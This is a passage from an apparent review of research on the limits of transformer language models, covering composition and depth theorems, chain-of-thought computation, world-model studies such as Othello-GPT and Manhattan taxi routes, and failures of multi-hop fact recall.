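The limit applies from about 1,200 entries, or from about 14,000 for a layer with 96 heads and 128 numbers per head. The minimum error rate that the proof guarantees never rises above a third, but the true rate may be much higher, because the proof allows for the most efficient messages possible, while a real layer can send only these weighted sums.

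Peng and colleagues remark that g plays a minimal role in the proof, since Xavier is simply given its value. The layer cannot look up an entry of f when the name to look up is not at the token where the answer must appear. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, isolate this difficulty in a task without composition. The input is a row of n bits and a number i, and the correct output is the i-th bit. If i is in the last token, where the answer must also appear, one small layer is enough. If i comes first and the answer must appear at a separate end token, one small layer is not enough, but two are.

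A second layer removes the obstacle in the indexing task, because the end token can pick up i in the first layer and use it in the second. Language models have many layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their composition theorem does not hold for more than one. They suspect that deeper networks have the same weakness, but they call their examples of chatbots failing on short prompts "anecdotal".

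The theorem also concerns joining facts listed in the prompt, which the deep models in Balesni and colleagues' study managed to do.

Peng and colleagues also asked whether a different kind of attention could avoid the limit. *Poly-attention* (2026) studies designs in which a head weighs more than two tokens together. It proves that one layer of one such design, Strassen-attention, still needs a number of heads that grows almost in proportion to n to compose three functions.

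### Networks with many layers

Peng and colleagues show that a program can reproduce the computation of a transformer of any fixed depth on a prompt of N tokens, using working memory proportional to log N. That is enough to keep track of a few positions in the prompt, but not to store a list of everything visited so far. The program saves memory by recalculating the values of earlier layers whenever it needs them.

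Some problems probably need more memory. One is derivability, the problem of deciding whether some chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. A solver that always guessed the right next step would only have to remember where it was. No known method works in so little memory without guessing, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. This conjecture is written L ≠ NL, where L is the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory and NL is the same class with guessing allowed. If it holds, no transformer of fixed depth can solve derivability for arbitrarily large prompts. The same is true of two standard kinds of logic problem, and of evaluating an arbitrary circuit of logical or arithmetic operations described in the prompt.

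Peng and colleagues believe this largely explains the failures in *Faith and Fate*, because multiplication and the list problem are both cases of circuit evaluation. That overstates the link, since circuit evaluation is hard in general but multiplication is an easy case. Complexity theorists have long known circuits of fixed depth that multiply whole numbers of any length, using gates that a transformer can imitate. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 got three-digit products wrong. It is also asymptotic, so it guarantees failure only beyond some unspecified prompt length.

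Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, later proved the first limit on deep networks that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The limit applies to decoders, the type behind all prominent language models, in which each token can gather information only from earlier tokens. For any fixed number of layers L, the task is to chain L functions, feeding each function's output into the next. An L-layer decoder can do this only if its size, measured by Hdp, grows as a power of the prompt length. With one more layer, a far smaller network is enough.

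The theorem is a strong result about depth, but it tells us little about any real model. It guarantees failure only when Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers of the size in the example above, Hdp is 12,288, so the guarantee applies only to prompts of at least 12,288²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than a thousand digits. Networks may well start to fail on much shorter prompts, but the theorem does not establish at what length.

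The proof also depends on tokens being unable to attend to later tokens. In an encoder, where each token can attend in both directions, roughly log L layers are enough for the same task. The network can save layers by combining neighbouring functions in pairs, all at once, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A problem can therefore need fewer layers than it has successive steps, because a network may be able to do some of the steps in parallel.

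State-space models, which read text in order while updating a memory of fixed size, have similar limits. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) derives a bound for these models when they have too few layers for the number of functions they must chain. For transformers, Chen and colleagues assume that each number in the network has limited precision, and according to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, nobody has yet proved a comparable limit for deep transformers without that assumption.

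### Why written steps add computation

A model can do more within these limits when it writes out its steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that one forward pass works like a circuit of fixed depth. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, because more tokens go through each layer, but not deeper. The depth grows only when the model produces a token and reads it back.

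On this account, the content of the written tokens matters as well as their number. If the model's chain of thought is replaced with meaningless filler tokens, the model still has more text to process, but all of it goes through the same layers at the same time. He et al. prove that when the chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, the model can do no better than the best circuit of fixed depth, whose accuracy they call the ceiling of the task.

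They tested this with a task about an object that has 60 possible orientations. The solver gets a list of rotations and must name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each one occurs doesn't help. He and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on this task at one in 60, which is chance. That figure rests on a conjecture, because proving it for the circuits that model a transformer would settle a long-open question in complexity theory.

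Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced that chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, and chance is 1.7%. They also trained networks to answer without a chain, giving them the correct orientation at every position during training. These networks could follow only the beginning of a long list:

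| Layers | Rotations followed in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Doubling the number of layers allowed nearly four times as many rotations, so these networks were not simply doing one step per layer. They still had a limit, which did not change when the list got longer.

Not every failure in the experiments was due to depth. When the researchers trained four-layer networks to write down only every second orientation, or fewer, accuracy stayed at chance. Yet networks of that depth could follow about 30 rotations in one pass, so they should easily have managed two per written step. Training also failed to find the fixed-depth circuit that He and colleagues know exists for another version of the task, so the four-layer networks without a chain did badly on it.

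The same caution applies to their tests of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Qwen3-32B reached 62% on lists of four rotations when it could finish its chain of thought, and no model in the family scored above 3% with filler or with no chain. But without a chain, the models did just as badly on versions of the task that a single pass can in principle solve. Written steps clearly helped, but the limit on what a single pass can compute cannot be the only reason the models needed them.

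A related question is how many written steps a problem requires. Following pointers through a list is a simple case. In the list 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, each number gives the position to read next. Starting from position 1, a solver reads 3, then reads 4 at position 3, 2 at position 4, and 5 at position 2. The solver applies the same function four times, and a model can write down one number for each lookup.

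Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot do much better than this. For a list of n entries, they show that some chains of lookups require a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as

√(n / Hdp).

They present this as a weakness of chain of thought, since the number of steps grows without limit as n grows. But the chains of lookups in their proof grow at the same rate, so the result amounts to roughly one written step per lookup. The constant in the proof is also small, so with the 12-head layer from the earlier example, the argument covers a chain of ten lookups only when the list has about 12 billion entries.

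Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, give an exact count of the steps needed by a simplified layer in which each head reads a single token instead of averaging over many. Applying a function t times takes exactly t written steps if the list is long enough, and neither extra heads nor higher precision reduce the number. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number of steps depends on the number of lookups, not the length of the list, so four lookups take four steps whether the list has a thousand entries or a million.

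These results explain how a model that fails when it answers immediately could succeed when it writes out intermediate steps, but they do not guarantee that it will. The model must still choose useful steps and carry them out correctly, and a longer chain gives errors more chances to accumulate.

### Knowing a rule and managing to apply it

Philosophers and cognitive scientists describe such cases by distinguishing competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how well a system does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction central to linguistics in 1965. People struggle with "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but many linguists hold that readers know the grammar and run short of working memory. With time or a pencil, they can usually work out that the rat died.

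Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this distinction to language models. To avoid assuming that a model knows things as a person does, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model can score well without being competent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of BERT, which had learned to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words. By that rule, "the doctor saw the lawyer" implies "the lawyer saw the doctor". Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers seldom ask whether a model that scores poorly might still be competent. They compare a model made to answer at once with a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it immediately on paper.

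Some linguists doubt that the comparison holds. Katzir (2026) lists the distinction between competence and performance as one of two architectural considerations about language models. The argument against applying it to them is that a person's errors vary with noise, tiredness and time, while a network uses the same layers on every run. If nothing comes between what the network has learned and what it outputs, a wrong answer shows that it has learned the wrong thing.

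This argument is weaker for models that can write before they answer. The same network may then fail in one pass and succeed in several hundred, so its weights can't account for the difference. People's failures are also a poor guide to where a model will run out of computation. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* reports that GPT-4 was highly accurate on sentences like the one about the rat even with three or four levels of nesting, which most readers can't follow.

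Researchers also disagree about where to look for a model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes looking at the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences, and treating its answers to questions about those sentences as performance. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which models often did worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. Comparing probabilities works for grammar but doesn't help much with composition. The probability that a model assigns to "Yoko Ono" after a question about the performer of *Imagine* also comes from one forward pass, so it is limited by the same shortage of steps as a written answer.

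### Whether the distinction excuses every failure

A more serious objection is that the distinction makes claims of competence impossible to refute. A defender can blame any wrong answer on the conditions of the test and define "ideal conditions" as generously as they like. A model that multiplies correctly once it has a calculator would then count as competent at multiplication.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute of this kind. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and accuracy fell, which they took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without running code. They may be right, but counting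 positions is part of solving the puzzle, so models that fail to count may also lack some of the ability to draw analogies.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a reasonable rule for when to keep crediting a system with a capacity after it fails, which is only when something else explains the failure better than a lack of that capacity would. Its example is that models have had difficulty counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that spelling the word out should help.

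The limited-computation view predicts that failures should shrink when a model gets more computation and the content of the question stays the same. This rules out tests that add hints, worked examples or calculators, because these supply part of the answer. If a model still fails with ample computation, that is evidence that it lacks competence. GPT-4 provided such evidence when it still had difficulty with long multiplication after writing out the steps, although accumulated errors may account for part of that difficulty.

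Success is harder to interpret when a model writes out intermediate steps. The steps add computation, but they also split one unusual question into several ordinary ones that are closer to the training text. "Who performed *Imagine*?" and "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" are both more common than "Who was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", so a pattern matcher should improve too. If models do better on two-hop questions after writing out the intermediate answer, they may have needed more computation, or they may be matching patterns.

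A cleaner test would add computation without adding words. Millière and Rathkopf point to Huginn, an experimental model that can run the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In one example, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The question and the weights stayed the same, and the model wrote no intermediate text that could resemble its training data. More repetitions also improved its results on reasoning benchmarks, though this does not show that the model used the extra passes to combine facts.

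Models and people should be judged by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should overlook performance errors in people while demanding near-perfect accuracy from models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people in such comparisons may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. But whether a shortage of computation excuses a failure depends on the ability being tested. A failure in one pass is little evidence about whether a model has the rule for joining facts, but it is direct evidence about whether the model can join them without writing out the steps.

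The view is weakest on the shortest problems. A two-hop question needs only two successive lookups, and the eight-layer networks that He and colleagues trained could follow about 110 rotations in a single pass. Large models have many more layers, so lack of depth alone cannot explain why they fail to get from *Imagine* to Lennon to Ono. The explanation also needs a claim about where the network stores its facts. For example, the fact linking Lennon to Ono may be stored in a layer before the one that identifies Lennon. None of the theorems imply such a claim, which is about how a particular network has organised its knowledge.

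## The view that models hold partial and inconsistent world models

On the partial-models view, the fragments a network learns tend to agree in situations that were common in training but can contradict each other in rarer ones, and the network has no single model that would resolve the contradiction. For example, it might store both facts about Lennon but fail to combine them because it encodes him differently in each.

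*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A street map without house numbers, for example, is still a good map. The partial-models view makes the stronger claim that a language model's world model is also inconsistent, like a map on which the streets leading out of a crossing depend on how the driver reached it.

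Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial worlds. Researchers know the rules of these worlds completely, so they can check what a network has learned against the truth.

### Reading a board from activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of discs placed much earlier.

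Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far, each given as a token that named a square, such as A4. The network received no board, colours or rules. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 human championship games. The network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. A third version trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorised games cannot explain.

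Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by fitting probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations after a given move. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7% when applied to the best layer of the synthetic version of the network. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% of squares on an untrained network given the same moves, so the low error evidently depended on training as well as the extra layer.

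Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a fixed linear probe cannot use it to identify black discs on every turn. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" got up to 99.6% of squares right.

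Part of the board state is easy to compute. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a probe can recover the board state even from an Othello network with a single layer. In the eight-layer network, the probe was 90.8% accurate at the first layer, which means it got about six squares wrong per board on average. Later layers correct most of these errors.

### Changing the board

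Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board to predict moves. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the square as the other colour. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, it averaged 2.68 errors against the same altered boards.

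The same test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach gave an average of 0.06 errors per board, against 2.59 without the edit. This is the stronger result, because a network that had only learned which moves usually follow a given sequence of moves would have no basis for predicting the next move on a board that no legal sequence produces.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer. Moving the activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction changed a disc's colour with 0.10 errors per position, and moving them towards "empty" erased a disc with 0.02 errors per position.

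These experiments show that the later layers use the network's representation of the board to select moves. They do not show how the earlier layers compute that representation, or whether the network has other ways of selecting a move.

### One model or many rules of thumb

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network does not always derive its moves from the board. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the top predictions were all legal. If the network derives its moves from the board, the probe should succeed at the earlier layer. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes legal before the probe could read the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The result was similar when they required the probe to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the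 squares that make each legal move possible.

They suggest that late in the game, when most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal, the network can use simpler cues, such as "an empty square surrounded by discs is legal", which would often be right. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors per position against 1.99 without the edit. They conclude that the network probably contains several circuits for the same task.

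On the stronger, rival reading, the network also has no general procedure for working out the board. On this view, it has a large collection of local heuristics, each covering some arrangement of moves and discs, and a probe reads their sum. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, one on Othello and one on arithmetic, that describe networks' computations as "bags of heuristics".

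Probes can't easily distinguish these readings. A linear probe adds up contributions from across the activations, so it would find the same board whether one procedure or hundreds of heuristics had produced it. Edits can't distinguish them either, because they overwrite the result without changing the process that produced it. The distinction also matters less as the heuristics cover more cases, since a collection that gives an illegal move once in 10,000 positions is as good as the rule for most purposes.

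The readings lead to different predictions about unusual cases, where few heuristics apply or several conflict. Researchers can test these predictions using only the network's outputs.

### Two tests for a coherent model

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the 2024 study that defined world models by behaviour, provides such tests. Vafa and colleagues treat its finite worlds as deterministic finite automata, in which the current state and the move determine the next state.

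In a small example, a robot starts at position 1, the left end of a corridor with four positions. It can step left (L) or right (R) but not through the end walls.

| Position | Allowed next step | Allowed next two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | RL, RR |
| 2 | L, R | LR, RL, RR |
| 3 | L, R | LL, LR, RL |
| 4 | L | LL, LR |

The first test, sequence compression, takes two histories that end in the same state. R and RRL both bring the robot to position 2, so a coherent model must allow the same continuations after both. If it allows RR after one but not the other, it fails the test for that pair.

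The second test, sequence distinction, takes two histories that end in different states. For example, R leads to position 2 and RR leads to position 3. Both positions allow a step in either direction, so no single step tells them apart. Two steps to the right tell them apart, because the second step is possible from position 2 but hits the wall from position 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that some continuation separates any two states that are really distinct, but it may be long.

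Vafa and colleagues use the shortest such continuations, those that stay legal from both states until their last step. They call the set of them the boundary between two states. RR belongs to the boundary between positions 2 and 3, and so does LRRR. Let D be the set of all continuations that are allowed from the first state and not from the second, and let B be the boundary. Let D′ and B′ be the same two sets according to the model. The test gives two scores:

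recall = |B ∩ D′| / |B|,  precision = |B′ ∩ D| / |B′|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. If RR and LRRR were the whole boundary and a model reproduced only RR, its recall would be 1/2. Language models give every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%. They estimate the scores from samples because the full sets are too large to check.

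The usual test of a model checks only whether its next step is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which predicts the legal next steps perfectly after every history has recovered the automaton, but a model that is nearly perfect by this measure may still be far from recovering it. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though its recall is zero.

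### Taxi routes and detours

They applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers generated the routes as shortest paths between the two points, as shortest paths after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, or as random walks.

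All the networks looked excellent by ordinary standards. For new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

The researchers also added detours by occasionally replacing a network's turn, as it generated a route, with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. They always left a valid way to the destination. The last column of the table shows the share of valid routes when they did this at 10% of turns.

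| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% / 20% | 6% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% / 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% / 100% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but 66% of the time when detours replaced 1% of turns. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 51% of the time when detours replaced 75% of turns.

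The first two networks' low scores on the two tests could result from the tests' 1% probability threshold rather than from an incoherent map. A network trained on shortest paths should give a wasteful turn less than 1% probability even if it encodes that the street exists, but the tests count that as a missing street. They also count it as a contradiction when a probability moves from 1.1% after one history to 0.9% after another. The detour results don't depend on a threshold. After an unexpected turn, these networks directed the taxi down streets that don't exist, which a driver with a coherent map would not do.

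The random-walk network failed the compression test half the time but handled detours well, so the two tests measure different things, and some inconsistency does little practical harm. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by this network's routes, adding false streets only when a route required them, and the map still contained streets running in impossible directions. To check whether random errors could explain this, they introduced such errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors in following an accurate map.

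### Two Othello networks

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two of the networks from the 2022 Othello study. The network trained on synthetic games passed and the one trained on championship games failed, though both have the same architecture and play the same game.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | Legal games with 10% replaced |
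|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 98% | 99% / 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Championship | 0% | 65% / 27% | 66% | 5% |

For the last two columns, some of the network's moves were replaced with random legal ones. A game has at most 60 moves, so replacing 1% of moves affected at most about 45% of games. Since 34% of the championship network's games became illegal, a single random move must usually have been enough to make the network play an illegal move.

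As with the wasteful turns, the championship network's compression score may partly reflect strategy. Experts avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games should give some legal moves a very low probability. But strategy does not explain why the network played illegal moves after an unexpected move.

Nevertheless, the probes in the 2022 study classified 90.6% of squares correctly at this network's best layer, far more than on an untrained network. The championship network had therefore learned a good deal about the board, but its play still failed in games unlike those it was trained on.

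Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks recover more structure when trained on random data than on real data. The difference might instead come from the amount of data, since the synthetic version had nearly 180 times as many games. The taxi networks give some reason to doubt that amount explains all of it, because the network trained on paths with traffic had about ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest paths but did no better. Random play and random walks visit many situations that sensible players and drivers avoid, so training only on sensible behaviour does less to teach a network what is possible in those situations.

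Large language models showed a similar mismatch in a seating puzzle with three people and three seats. The clues "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3", so any further clue must be consistent with both pairs or with neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was 21%. The test is strict, because one disagreement over any of five further clues counts as a failure. If disagreements were independent, that score would correspond to agreement on about 73% of single clues, which is still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements. The models could also write out their reasoning first, so a shortage of layers does not obviously explain the result. All eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the scores may not apply to models in use in 2026.

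### Orbits and the law of gravitation

Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained those shapes with a law of force that also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this history to ask whether a network that predicts well has also learned the underlying mechanism.

The inductive bias probe examines how a network learns something new. Researchers train the network further on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then look at its answers for other inputs. If the network has organised its knowledge around those states, it should give similar answers for similar states. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method does not look inside the network.

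They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets it had not seen. They then trained it further to give the force on a planet. Newton's law states that this force is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the rest poorly.

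A larger version of the experiment, with thousands of simulated systems, used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a check, the search was also run on predictions from a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it found Newton's law in all five samples.

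The formulas are better understood as failed attempts to summarise predictions that follow no simple law, because all five samples came from one network after the same further training. Vafa and colleagues instead interpret the formulas as showing that the network applies a different law to each sample.

The comparison with the simple method is also somewhat unfair, because that method received each planet's mass directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a list of positions does not reveal it. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system, which left distance as the only unknown that varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too failed to recover the law.

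A more basic objection is that the network did not need to model forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a network with an accurate model of ellipses could have predicted all of them. The study shows that predicting orbits almost perfectly does not require Newton's law, but it does not rule out that the network had a different coherent model. The researchers acknowledge that their method can only test for a model specified in advance.

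They also gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. Their training data included a great deal of physics, so this looks like a failure to apply available knowledge. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

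The same study suggests that networks may keep the distinctions between states that matter for the next token and partly lose the others. When the researchers trained an Othello network further to output the board, many of its wrong boards allowed the same moves as the true one. They also trained networks on a five-position version of the corridor above. On new tasks, these networks gave more similar answers for positions that allow the same next steps, such as 2 and 3, than for positions that don't.

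A transformer already trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy on the new task of identifying which player has more discs, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. Yet the trained transformer was no closer to the true board than the untrained one by the inductive bias measure. The measure evidently misses some of what the network learned from training on the game.

### When an agent must have a world model

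A network can find 97% of shortest paths with an incoherent map, but there is a limit to what a collection of fragments can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of distant goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, where the agent sees the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal consists of up to n subgoals to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible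 chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. An examiner asks the agent to bring about one of two results over the next 100 presses, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. Each option begins with a different action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. A competent agent picks the more likely result. If the examiner varies k and the agent's choice switches when k is about 30, the probability must be about 0.3.

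If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals, 0.07 for goals with 101 and 0.02 for goals with 1,001, given a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does well enough on goals with sufficiently many subgoals.

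The bound leaves room for partial models. For a transition with a probability of 0.01 and goals with 101 subgoals, it guarantees only an error below 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore have learned nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals extend only one step ahead need not have a world model, because its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. Similarly, in the corridor, single steps could not distinguish positions 2 and 3.

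Their experiment suggests the strict condition on failures may not be necessary. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, but the recovered model still became more accurate as average performance on long goals improved. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly see.

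The theorem is compatible with the taxi results. A network that gets lost after a few detours lacks the flexibility that the theorem assumes, so the theorem does not guarantee that it has a coherent map. The theorem does not rule out a map either, because an agent may have a good model and plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues prove only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

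Applying the theorem to a language model would require evidence that the model succeeds at nearly all goals of some length in a given environment, and a high score on ordinary questions doesn't show this. Even an agent that met the condition might not have a full causal model, because the probabilities of moving from one state to the next do not in general determine which of two variables that change in the same step affects the other. An agent could therefore reach all its goals and still lack the information to predict what would happen if someone changed one of those variables directly.

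## Do models fail when they know every part?

A failure is relevant to the dispute between the three views only if the model knows the facts it failed to combine. The compositionality gap isolates these failures by excluding questions with any part that the model cannot answer.

Press and colleagues proposed this measure in 2022. They asked GPT-3 models about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the models often failed a combined question even when they answered both of its parts correctly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports the same failure in newer models such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. It also covers tasks other than trivia, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

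### Counting the gap

The data in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, allow a worked count. They gave Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, questions that need two to four facts, and also asked for each fact separately. The model got 721 two-hop questions wrong. In 301 of these it also got at least one part wrong, so a missing fact may be to blame. In the other 420 it answered every part correctly. It got the parts and the whole right in 609 further cases, so the gap is

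420 / (420 + 609) = 41%.

The same calculation for longer questions, and for the older model GPT-J-6B, gives:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3-8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

These figures may overstate the failure to combine facts, because a model that answers a sub-question correctly may have guessed, or may recall the fact only under the wording tested. Suppose a model recalls any given fact under 90% of wordings and combines facts perfectly. A joined question puts both facts in a new wording, so the model would recall both only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and show a gap of 19%. With eight facts, the gap would be 57%.

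Memorised answers distort the count in the other direction. A model may correctly name the United States as host of the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born only because it has often seen her and the country mentioned together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* therefore leaves out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training text. Balesni and colleagues take its results to mean that memorisation explains most, but not all, of models' success without written steps.

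### Facts that no text had joined

Balesni and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They made up 693 such families and trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. For 450 families, the training data included both the single facts and a question that required combining them, answered with and without written steps, so the models had plenty of practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and were then tested on combining them.

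None of the four models beat chance without written steps. The two open models also failed by a more sensitive measure, which compared the probability of the correct city with that of a city taken from another family. The correct city was hardly any more probable at any point in training.

The failure probably can't be explained only by the network storing the second fact in too early a layer. If facts were stored at random depths, they would be in the right order about half the time, so a model with only this problem should answer about half the questions. The researchers also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces, but accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. This is good evidence, though not conclusive, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts.

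In another attempt, they rewarded the network for representing the bridge partway through its layers. It learned to do so for the families it practised on, but not for new ones.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents Hay differently in the two facts. Training on the marriage teaches it to produce the name "Hay" as output, while training on the birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as input. A lookup that works on the input form may fail on the output form. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it back as input. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, but it accounts for why the model recalls each fact perfectly and succeeds with written steps, yet fails without them even when the facts are in the right order.

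### Where latent joining does appear

The same study found settings in which models beat chance without writing out intermediate steps. In one, the two facts about a family always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence that the model joined the facts, because Russ then appears near Showing and the network can learn a direct link between them. When facts about ten other families separated the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance.

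Llama 3 8B also combined some facts that appeared in the prompt among facts about ten other families. In this setting, it did not need to recall either fact and could attend to both at once.

The most convincing success came when a model joined an invented fact to a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No training text could have linked her to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the joined questions. If it had joined every pair of facts it knew, it would have answered about 64% (0.99 × 0.65). The model can join facts without writing out the intermediate step, but it did so in only about a third of the cases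 where it knew both facts.

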